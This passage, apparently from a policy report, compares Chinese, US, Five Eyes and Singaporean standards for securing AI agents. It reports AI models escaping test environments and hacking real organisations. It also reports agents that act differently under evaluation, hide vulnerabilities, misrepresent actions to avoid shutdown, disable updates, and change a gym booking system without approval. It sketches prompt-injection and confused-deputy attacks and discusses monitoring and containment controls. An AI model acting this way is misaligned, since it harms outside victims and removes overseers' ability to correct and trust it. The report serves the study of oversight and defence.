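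| What data may it touch? | No private or sensitive data | Only what strict permissions allow, with secure erasure at the end | Data that suits the task and the law, with human approval before sensitive data goes out |
| Who assesses it before use? | Cloud providers assess their machines | An assessment is necessary, but MLex names no assessor | The deployer grades the risk and checks permissions, and the provider assesses the model |
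| Who answers for harm? | No rule reported | No rule reported | Individual users have "direct responsibility", and companies answer for results and risks |

The advice differs most on sensitive data. CNCERT and the association told ordinary people to keep such data away from OpenClaw altogether. AIIA instead tells deployers to decide whether data may leave their own systems, and tells providers to find and mask sensitive information in the agent's long-term memory. These precautions are useful, but they assume the agent will handle sensitive data. A strict ban would make an agent far less useful for reading email or sorting invoices, the tasks the companies were selling it for.

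Part of the gap comes from the texts having different readers. The March guidance has separate advice for businesses, which may well allow sensitive data under some conditions. The AIIA guide addresses companies and individuals together, so a single ban would have been hard to write. It could still have given individuals their own rule, as it did when it gave them direct responsibility. The six Western cyber agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks, so this limit isn't unique to Chinese officials. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, also published advice, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), in May.

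The AIIA guide's reference list has three entries: the ministry's dos and don'ts, the public security centre's alert and AIIA's own notice of 12 March. The list omits the stricter guidance of 22 March, even though the guide came out more than two weeks later. All three entries date from the same three days, so the companies may have compiled the list in mid-March and never updated it, rather than ignored advice they disliked.

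The row on harm is the weakest evidence in the table. There is no particular reason for a warning about insecure software to cover who pays for damage, and none of the reports on the official texts mentions such a rule. But by not addressing the question, the official bodies leave it to the law, whereas the AIIA guide includes a rule that, in the case of individuals, favours the providers.

### Agents that deal with other agents

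On 29 July TC260 published two draft practice guides, one on interaction between agents and one on AI browsers. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) says they offer security practices for providers of browsers, agents and tools. Comments on the interaction draft closed two weeks later, on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). TC260 had allowed about as long for the OpenClaw draft. A comment period this short favours companies whose staff already follow the committee's work.

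MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists the standard's subjects as identity checks, access control, secure communication, risk management, the registration and discovery of agents, and their use of tools. The dangers include "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent invents something and others build on it. Suppose a hotel's agent wrongly tells a traveller's agent that a booking can be cancelled for free. The traveller's agent passes this on to a third agent, which trusts it and approves the expense. To catch the error, the third agent would have to compare the claim with the hotel's published terms, because an identity check would only confirm that the agents are genuine.

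A rule on human approval appears in another TC260 text, a proposed national standard on how agents process data. SESEC describes four principles:

- The system checks permissions while the agent is working, for instance each time it retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory.
- An agent gets access only to approved resources and passes on as little background information as possible.
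- Rules that apply to a piece of data also apply to anything the agent makes from it, such as a summary.
- High-impact settings need stronger controls, including verification by two people "where necessary".

The third principle covers a case that ordinary access rules can miss. If an agent may not send out a patient's file, it may not send out a summary of the file either. The restriction has to apply to every copy or summary, which is technically harder than restricting access to one folder.

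The high-impact settings are critical infrastructure, state authorities and risky operations that run automatically. Verification by two people is stricter than the one-person approval in the AIIA guide. Anthropic's objection to approving every action is weaker here because the proposal would apply to far fewer actions. Some deployers would still have to pay two people to verify an agent's work when they had hoped the agent would save them a salary.

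In OWASP's example of the clerk who pays a fraudster, a second clerk who reads the same explanation from the agent may make the same mistake. The two-person rule works better if one of them checks something the agent can't influence, for example by phoning the supplier. The words "where necessary" leave room for a later draft to limit the rule or for deployers to avoid it.

### Inspur and the GB/Z 185-2026 series

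China's first national standards for connecting agents came from a different committee, though CESI led the work there too. The GB/Z 185-2026 series gives agents identity codes and describes how they should present their abilities, find each other, communicate and call tools. The number of documents in the series is unclear. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight, while 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, counts seven, though both list the same seven subjects.

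Companies played a large part in writing the series. 马 reports that CESI worked with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and Inspur's business software company. In Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026), an industry ministry official said the ministry had organised more than 70 leading companies, universities and institutes, with over 100 experts. The larger number may include organisations that joined only part of the work.

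Inspur was unusually open about its influence. It sells enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to manage accounts, orders and stock, and said it was the first such vendor to take part. A manager told 马 that Inspur had turned its experience of designing, securing and deploying agents into clauses of the standards. This supports the argument that vendors contribute knowledge others lack, since an agent that orders parts needs to work with this kind of software. It also fits the narrowing hypothesis, because if a clause describes what Inspur's product already does, Inspur can comply with almost no extra work while a competitor has to rebuild.

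The statement is limited evidence of Inspur's influence. Inspur doesn't identify a single clause, and a company has good reason to exaggerate its role in a national standard to its customers. The other drafters could also have objected to a clause that only Inspur's software met. Testing the claim would require the successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change.

In any case, Inspur gained a head start by trying the agent protocols in December 2025, about six months before the standards appeared. It was one of the first 27 or so organisations to do so. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the internet regulator, called for wider use of such standards. Inspur could then offer customers a product it had already tested against them.

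Also, nobody had much experience to contribute. In November, Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told 科技日报 that connections between agents from different companies and platforms were still in technical trials. Standardising these connections so early can help companies agree on message formats before each builds its own, but it makes it harder to know which security rules will work.

The standards are GB/Z documents, which means they are guidance. 赵 reports that they set up unified identity checks and a way to trace what agents do, and that companies can use them to develop products faster. Liu Xiangang, a vice-president of CESI, said standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them were still to come. So the series helps agents from different companies work together before it specifies how to audit them.

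### A mandatory standard led by China Mobile

The most consequential text, a mandatory national standard for agent security, is still unfinished. The Standardization Administration approved work on it in July 2026. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a reprint from a telecoms newspaper, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the standard, and China Mobile leads the drafting with CESI and CNCERT, so a vendor is helping to write rules that will bind both itself and its competitors.

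According to SESEC, the standard proposed in the spring would cover how agents identify themselves, use permissions and tools, and collect data. It would also require logs, monitoring, an emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have duties. This is a broad list for a text led by a vendor. It resembles the draft that four China Mobile employees submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force the same month, which also includes tests of human control and remote shutdown.

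The objections were mainly about making the rules binding. SESEC reports that the meaning of "intelligent agent" was still unclear, that the technology was immature and that some participants feared harm to innovation. SESEC doesn't say who they were. The objection about the definition is reasonable whoever made it, because a company needs to know whether a binding rule applies to its product. An unclear definition matters much less in a practice guide that people can ignore.

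The standard's scope may already have narrowed. In spring, the proposal covered agents that could use tools to carry out tasks, whether they ran on phones, computers, wearables or in the cloud. By July, the standard focused on agents offered to the public, which could exclude agents a company builds for its own staff. But the two descriptions come from different sources, and the earlier one may have left out the limit to public agents.

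Xinhua's article says the standard will provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing. If an agent had to pass an independent test before its provider could sell it, China would have the external verification that the AIIA guide leaves out. The article also shows how China Mobile benefits from leading the work. It presents the approval as proof that the company's AI security skills are among the best in the country and describes influence over rules as a competitive strength.

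A national plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for better assessment and filing of agents and for security risk assessments of AI in important fields, according to the legal scholar 赵精武 (2026) in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*. Filing means registering a service with the authorities, which isn't on the AIIA guide's checklist. He argues that agent security is more than a private matter of how a company protects its systems or how sensibly a person uses them, because failures can spread through the industry and affect huge numbers of people. On that view, it makes little sense to leave individual users to bear the consequences.

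## NIST as convener of industry-led standards

China is preparing a mandatory standard for agents, but NIST, the main US standards agency, has no power to impose one. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and it can't inspect a company, fine it or order it to withdraw a product. It asks companies and others what agent standards should contain, publishes voluntary guidance, and leaves industry to write most of the standards.

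Two parts of NIST do most of its work on agents. The Information Technology Laboratory publishes cybersecurity guidance that companies around the world use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models and works directly with the companies that develop them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. On 29 September 2026, the president ordered a change of term from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST calls AI agents "SI agents" in its newest documents.

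### Why a government agency wants companies to lead

In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards. A 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, requires federal agencies to use such standards where practical instead of writing their own. NIST's plan for agents follows that tradition.

NIST also gave economic reasons when it launched its agent initiative in February 2026. If people can't rely on agents, or agents can't work with outside systems, developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". Another stated aim is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST therefore promotes the same industry that it advises on security. The two jobs are often compatible, because a bank is unlikely to buy an agent it can't trust, but they conflict when the safest advice is not to use an agent at all.

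The administration's wider policy also favors cooperation with industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under its three "pillars":

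- Industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops. It also works with other agencies to keep the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies.
- Open protocols. NIST looks for obstacles that keep agents from different suppliers from working together. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, pays for the development and security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
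- Research. NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security tests, partly so that consumers can compare products.

NIST's tests could become the most useful part of its work for buyers. If NIST ran the same attacks against competing agents and published the results, customers could see which ones failed without relying on the sellers. So far NIST has committed only to developing tests, not to testing every important product or naming the ones that do badly.

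None of the pillars covers incident reporting, limits on use or help for people harmed. NIST addressed reporting later, but in a document it wrote with two security agencies after a series of serious incidents.

### From questions to published guidance

The initiative brought together work that had already started. The main steps in 2026 were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January | NIST requests information on securing agents |
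| February | It invites comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation |
| 17 February | It launches the initiative |
| 9 March | Comments on securing agents close |
| 2 April | Comments on the concept paper close |
| From April | Planned listening sessions with particular sectors |
| 14 May | Workshop on AI incidents |
| 16 October | NIST and two security agencies publish practices for agent incidents |
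| 2 November | NIST announces its report on the May workshop |

The concept paper covers how to establish who is acting and what they are allowed to do, both of which become harder with agents. If an employee lets an agent book travel with the employee's login, the company's records show only the employee, even if the agent made a strange purchase by itself. If the agent has its own identity, the records can show that it acted on the employee's behalf, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

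Control overlays are more detailed than a general guide. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for one type of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for several agents working together. An overlay for groups of agents could, for instance, specify how one agent may pass permissions to another. Federal agencies already have to choose their controls from the catalogue, so the overlays, though voluntary, could affect what agencies demand from suppliers and influence the market more than a general guide does.

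NIST planned the listening sessions to discuss "barriers to AI adoption" in particular sectors, with a focus on agents. Participants could raise security concerns as barriers; a hospital, for example, might say that it doesn't trust agents with patient records. But the phrase implies that low adoption is the problem to solve, so someone who thinks hospitals are adopting agents too quickly would have to start by disputing that premise.

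The May workshop had a broader scope. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere took part, and it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. For future work, NIST listed updating its main guide to incident response and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. The Chinese guide from AIIA already divides these responsibilities, partly in its authors' favour. NIST had still not done so in November, so companies and everyone else have time to influence the result.

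NIST also hosts slides that show what companies can contribute. In them, Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to list the accounts and keys a system uses, map where its data goes, document how it fails, and work out what they can isolate "without breaking production", all before anything goes wrong. Someone who had never shut down part of a working system and seen what else stopped would struggle to write the last item. The customer has to do all four, which is natural in advice from a team that helps customers.

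### The October document on agent incidents

NIST's most detailed text on agents to date came after a summer of AI security incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

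NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the response. CAISSI wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The text credits no company as an author, so it counts as independently authored, even though NIST had spent months listening to companies. The ten practices are voluntary and follow an incident from start to finish:

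| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls, prepare staff and the organisation |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence, contain and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly |

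The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply" to deployers. The work falls first on the companies that make the models, whereas OWASP's guidelines on rogue agents leave nearly all of it to whoever runs the agent.

The agencies also created a new category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be "explicit or implicit", and the incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

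In Anthropic's example, an agent passes on a message through a calendar invitation. This might not count as an incident under the older federal definition, but it could well count under the new one, since the user had implicitly ruled out sending messages. Somebody would still have to decide whether the action was "significant".

The definition excludes prompt injection. In a footnote, the agencies explain that an agent that follows text planted by an attacker is still acting on an instruction. The case of the agent that resigned on its user's behalf would therefore count as an ordinary cyberattack, covered by existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents. The distinction is logical but awkward in practice, because a company that finds an agent copying files has to stop the copying first and may need days to learn whether an attacker caused it.

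Under the technical controls, agents should run on infrastructure that the operator uses once and then discards, and should reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should close off any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, and enforce their policy automatically. They should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". People, and not only other AI systems, should test the controls before use. That last recommendation goes against common practice. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments.

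These controls are evidence against the claim that requirements are vague when vendors don't write them. But NIST had already collected comments from companies and held its workshop, so the controls don't show that vendors' knowledge is unnecessary. The document suggests that an agency can learn from vendors without letting them write the text, which is probably the best argument for NIST's approach.

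The agencies also tell developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson describes their task as assessing the controls and monitoring that companies use when testing agents. Some critics object that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few little-known non-profits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. Established firms have more experience of break-ins, but many also sell security products to AI companies or belong to alliances with them. An auditor from outside that market may know less about networks but be freer to criticise.

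### Victims of an escaped agent

In a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's playbook for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The title almost certainly refers to the October document.

The agencies tell developers to open a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a small web shop. The shop's owner may see only logins from an unfamiliar address. If the developer has noticed the escape and follows the guidance, it contacts the owner. If the owner finds the break-in first and guesses where it came from, the owner can report it through the developer's channel.

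But the criticism is largely fair. The guidance is for the company whose agent caused the harm, while the owner needs to know how to recognise an attack by an agent, what evidence to keep, and who will pay for the repairs. None of the ten practices is about compensation. All of them are voluntary, so the owner can't insist that the developer follow any of them. The agencies could have written a companion guide for victims without new legal powers, so NIST's lack of authority only partly excuses the gap.

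In its press release on the document, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", although the definition also includes incidents that affect nobody outside. A developer that relied on the press release might not count an escape that it stopped in time, though such an escape could warn others before anyone is hurt.

### Whether the comments changed NIST's text

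The table compares four comments on NIST's request for information with what the agency later published. The comments come from an AI company, a security vendor, a trade association and a civil society group.

| Who commented | Request | Closest later text from NIST | Could the comment explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terms for harm by an agent that is functioning normally | The definition of a control incident | Possibly, since the match is close |
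| Okta | Digital identities for agents | The concept paper and research on identity | Unlikely, since NIST had already begun in February |
| ACT, for app developers | Don't assume that every developer has a large cloud firm's capacity | Incident practices mainly for developers of highly capable agents | Weakly, since the subject explains the audience |
| Mallah, for the Future of Life Institute | Checks by people with no commercial interest, and fast ways to stop agents | Practices on outside auditors and on terminating agents | Possibly, but only in part |

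Anthropic's comment most closely matches the October document. In a footnote, the agencies quoted the federal definition of an incident, which Anthropic had criticised, and explained why control incidents need a separate definition. They gave "initiating unauthorized communications" as an example of an incident that might not be a cyberattack.

Even so, these texts are not enough to prove that Anthropic caused the change. The agencies don't credit any comment for the definition. Between March and October, NIST also held its workshop, and several companies' agents broke into other people's systems without being told to. Those break-ins alone would have been a good reason to write a definition for uninstructed behaviour. Proof would require NIST's working drafts or a response to each comment.

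If Anthropic did influence the definition, it made the definition broader. The new category covers failures that the old one missed, and Anthropic's own agents could produce those failures.

The October document matches Mallah's requests less closely. Mallah wanted people without a commercial interest to identify an agent's risks, while the auditors in the October document mainly check the developer's controls. Both texts include ways to stop an agent quickly, but Mallah asked for a simple interface that users could operate themselves, whereas the agencies wrote for developers and gave them the tools. The ten technical controls don't include two of Mallah's other ideas, permissions that expire and a cap on how many other agents an agent may create.

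Trade associations also got the voluntary guidance they had asked for, but NIST would have published voluntary guidance whatever they said.

### The White House Accord

The White House has since made a separate arrangement with the largest developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is about AI models in general, but controls on models affect the agents that companies build from them. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell agents, did not sign.

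The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

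Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It should also aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

An outside auditor meets the definition of external verification, so the accord goes further than the self-checks in AIIA's guide. But this verification is weak because the company chooses and pays the auditor and, as Stan notes, has no deadline for finishing the audit. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the company didn't write, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work. The accord's list of deadlines includes neither condition. A company could hire an auditor in December, limit the audit to a few controls and still meet its commitment.

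### Who writes the January standards

The companies apparently write the standards themselves. The commitment is for each company to have minimum "internal" standards in place, and the published deadlines list no outside drafter. Stan lists nobody from NIST among the officials at the December meeting. If each company writes its own standards, there could be six different minimums, and the auditor would check each company against its own rules.

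According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish around 12 February. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks that include "model control and accountability". The companies' standards are due almost two weeks before the task force's time runs out, so any common rules that follow will probably have to start from six existing sets of company rules, which will be easier to defend than stricter ones will be to introduce.

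Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokers. FINRA writes rules for brokers, but the commission generally has to approve them and can punish brokers itself. An AI organisation without a regulator overseeing it would be more like the vendor alliances than like FINRA.

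NIST's October document would be a sensible starting point for the January standards. It already covers shutdown, monitoring, outside auditors and notifying the government, and all six companies could adopt the same text. The published deadlines don't require the companies to use it, or to publish the standards they write.

### For and against convening

The case for NIST as a convener is that it can't order companies to follow its advice, and they are more likely to follow it willingly if they have helped to shape it. NIST also makes adoption easier by building on what companies already use. In the October document, the agencies label most of the technical controls with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a security team that works with the framework can see where those controls fit. Whether AI companies will follow the practices is still unknown.

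As a convener, NIST also hears from more people than a vendor alliance does. Mallah and Anthropic submitted comments through the same process, and the public can read both. An alliance doesn't have to invite its critics or publish what they say. NIST can also combine knowledge that competitors might not share with each other, such as how their agents escaped from tests.

The main objection is that consultation doesn't determine who writes the rules afterwards. In the first pillar, NIST's guidelines only "inform" standards that industry develops, so industry can leave out a strong recommendation. NIST has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to refuse to cite a weak standard. It can publish a better text of its own, but buyers may not notice it.

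The accord shows how far industry-led standard-setting can go when the government also steps back from drafting. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the accord includes outside auditors, but it describes the January standards well.

NIST's record this year is better than the phrase "industry-led" suggests. Its strongest text on agents sets out practices that three public agencies wrote themselves after hearing from industry. But they produced it only after agents had broken into real organisations, and eight months after NIST had launched an initiative that companies were supposed to lead.

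## Joint guidance written by government cyber agencies

Before writing the October document with NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with four foreign partners on 30 April and 1 May 2026. The guide would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Singapore's government published advice on agents around the same time, and it is a useful comparison because companies helped much more with it.

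### The six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guide with CISA, the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Australian edition has no acknowledgements section, names no company as an author, contributor or sponsor, and doesn't mention a public consultation. The agencies therefore appear to have written the guide independently of companies, although they could have shown companies a draft without saying so.

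The agencies still have interests of their own. They have to deal with break-ins and get no credit for the hours AI agents save, so they may lean towards caution. Their governments may push them to encourage adoption instead. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reprints CISA's announcement, in which acting director Nick Andersen said the agency was committed to supporting AI adoption in the US.

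### Five kinds of risk

The guide sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario or a shorter example.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only once, or separates its parts poorly | An attacker takes over a scheduling tool in a customer support system and gets as far as refunds |
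| Behaviour | An agent does something harmful or unexpected | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between agents and tools | One agent makes up a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an outcome | Several agents help to approve a payment wrongly, and each log shows only part of the story |

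In the broad behaviour category, the agencies warn that an agent may act differently during an evaluation, hide a vulnerability it has found, or misrepresent what it did to avoid being shut down. Although no vendor is among its authors, the guidance covers subjects close to those that NIST dropped from its 2024 risk profile and that Anthropic wanted back.

In another scenario in this category, an agent installs security patches and has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to delete those logs, but the agent can, so it deletes them. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, because someone with few privileges gets a more powerful program to act for them.

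### Controls from design to operation

The agencies group their recommendations by stage. The design stage is mainly for developers, the development stage for developers and vendors, and the last two stages for vendors and operators, who correspond to deployers. This is clearer than OWASP's commands, which don't say who must follow them, but the division is still loose. For example, operators "may want to reference" the design advice when they choose an agent.

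For the patching agent, the advice would work roughly like this:

1. In design, the developer gives the agent its own cryptographic identity and builds in points where a person can interrupt it.
2. In development, testers attack it in a sandbox and look for loopholes through which it could reach its goal in an unsafe way. The developer also makes it possible to return to an earlier version.
3. At deployment, the operator starts with narrow access, writes explicit "do-not-do" rules and runs the agent where it can't write to the logs.
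4. In operation, the system checks who is asking before each request. It also holds any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The insider's request would fail the identity check. If the operator had set up that check badly, the agent still couldn't alter the logs, and a person would still have to approve the deletion. The guide recommends overlapping layers because any one may fail.

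Most of this is ordinary security practice, such as least privilege, short-lived credentials, monitoring and a register of approved agents. Vendors sell products for much of it. The guide also calls for agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code", which is close to what TRACE does with special chips. If OPAQUE or AMD had helped write the guide, this clause would look like self-interest. Its inclusion in a guide written by government agencies suggests that a requirement matching a vendor's product is weak evidence of the vendor's influence.

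The agencies also address Anthropic's objection to having a person approve every action. They suggest that several agents check moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The designer or operator decides which actions need a person's approval, so the agent can't exempt itself. The scheme saves staff time, but agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and the agencies don't tell operators to use different models.

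The guide recommends methods associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for analysing failures that no single part explains. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions between people, software and equipment, including cases where every component works as designed. A related method, CAST, does the same after an incident. In the payment example, investigators would ask which agent produced the wrong result and why the system let it pass to the next agent. In this area, the agencies found specialised expertise outside the companies that sell agents.

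### Advice that could cost vendors sales

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including "reducing or eliminating low-value processes", which may be less risky. For example, a company that wants an agent to compile a weekly report could first check whether anyone reads it. If the company then cancels the report, vendors of agents and agent security products make no sale.

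The wording is mild, since organisations "should also consider" this "where possible". TC260's January draft, which technology companies helped to write, gave similar advice, so the idea is not unique to texts written without vendors.

The guide would also restrict how companies promote tools to agents. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies therefore want descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. This would shift business from companies with exaggerated descriptions to those with better tools but duller descriptions.

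The guidance concludes that organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. Vendors could easily accept the first recommendation, but the second is harder for them because efficiency is much of what they sell.

### How firm the limit on tasks is

The guide's strictest sentence, in the introduction, says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The conclusion is milder and advises deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier ones may follow. The recommendations fit the conclusion better, since they describe giving agents more autonomy over time and explain how to approve high-stakes actions.

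The agencies' own summaries also differ. The Australian notice of 1 May (ASD's ACSC, 2026) keeps the limit, telling organisations to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. CISA's announcement, as reprinted by HSToday, tells them to "begin with" such tasks. A CISA bulletin on the guide (2026) mentions limits on an agent's access but not on its tasks. The NSA's press release of 30 April (2026) recommends only incremental deployment and safeguards.

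A manager who read only the American summaries would therefore get weaker advice than one who read the Australian notice. This looks like narrowing that could have happened without a vendor asking for it. Press officers shorten text, and the guide's conclusion contained a milder phrase they could use. American policy favours adoption, which may also have made that phrase more attractive.

An Australian incident in August showed that the limit would not be enough by itself. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Few people would call booking a gym class a high-risk task, so a user who judged only the task would have missed the danger. The harm came from what the booking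 system let the assistant do.

The agency used the case to illustrate its warning about agents that reach a goal through a loophole. Its guide would help the user prevent a repeat, for example by requiring approval for irreversible changes, but it does nothing for the customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

### What the guide leaves out

The guide calls governance, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". But the text is advice, so an organisation can ignore them without penalty. The agencies also disclaim liability for losses that result from relying on the guide.

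Apart from the limit on tasks and the means to interrupt an agent, the guide contains only weak obligations beyond technical advice. The agencies recommend "regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures", which comes close to external verification. But this is half of one item in a long list, and it doesn't say how independent the reviewer must be, so the company that sold the security system might be able to send its own consultants. The Australian edition ends with a telephone number for reporting cyber incidents, but the guide doesn't require organisations to report them. It tells organisations to assign responsibility for errors internally, but doesn't call for compensating anyone outside the organisation.

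It also has no measurable thresholds. Organisations should classify actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility, but two hospitals could apply those criteria to the same agent and reach opposite conclusions. The guide sets no minimum period for keeping logs, whereas CAICT's guide with seven companies specifies six months.

The agencies say gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, which partly excuses the lack of a pass mark. Under those conditions, a pass mark could give false confidence, as the averaged scores in China Mobile's proposal can. But the agencies could specify how many months to keep logs without better evaluation methods.

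Engineers from the companies might have made some of the details easier to apply. The guide lists "network egress", meaning traffic that leaves an organisation's network, among the actions that need a person's review or approval. Read literally, this would require someone to review or approve every web page an agent opens and every email it sends outside the organisation. The agencies probably meant unusual or sensitive transfers, and someone who runs agents every day would have quickly spotted the problem. The advice to use "storage-efficient logging methods" is also vague, because it doesn't name one.

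### Singapore's addendum for system owners

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) involved companies more openly. It published a draft on securing agents on 22 October 2025 and invited comments until the end of December (CSA, 2025). It published the final version, *Securing Agentic AI* (CSA, 2026), on 17 June 2026. The document supplements CSA's general guidelines on AI security from 2024 and addresses "system owners", the organisations responsible for an AI system.

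CSA developed the addendum with industry, government and international partners, according to Rahmat Lim's *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026), a law firm summary that doesn't name the partners. Two business responses to the draft are public. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore submitted its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025) on 30 December, and CrowdStrike submitted its *Request for Comment Response* (2025) a day later. CrowdStrike strongly supported the draft and particularly liked that it starts from an agent's capabilities. Security vendors such as CrowdStrike also benefit commercially from guidance that has system owners look for weak points.

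The draft kept its main features after the consultation. CrowdStrike described the draft, and Rahmat Lim describes the final version, as assessing risks by capability and covering an agent's whole lifecycle. Both versions are for system owners, so the consultation didn't move the main burden from providers to deployers. But these descriptions are too general to show whether a "should" became a "may".

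To find the risks, an owner maps each step of the agent's work and looks for where an attacker could interfere. This helps a security team more than a general warning about prompt injection. Suppose a bank's agent reads a new customer's documents, checks them against a database and opens an account. A fraudster could hide instructions in the documents, so the bank might let the agent that reads them extract names and numbers but not open accounts.

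The addendum's examples include automated client onboarding, fraud detection and coding assistants. Onboarding and fraud detection normally involve personal or financial data, so they are hardly "non-sensitive". Singapore is explaining how to secure uses that the six agencies tell organisations to avoid in their introduction. Companies may have wanted those examples, but CSA had its own reasons to include them. It presented the addendum as a way to benefit from AI, and a guide limited to harmless tasks would be of little use to a bank that had already decided to use agents.

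CSA also wrote a discussion paper with FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, under nearly the same title. *Securing Agentic AI* argues that conventional controls are necessary but not sufficient, and it identifies open problems that need investment. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it calls security a "shared responsibility", in this case of developers, vendors, businesses, users, regulators and researchers. Vendors are evidently not the only ones who leave open who must do what.

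### Singapore's study of OpenClaw

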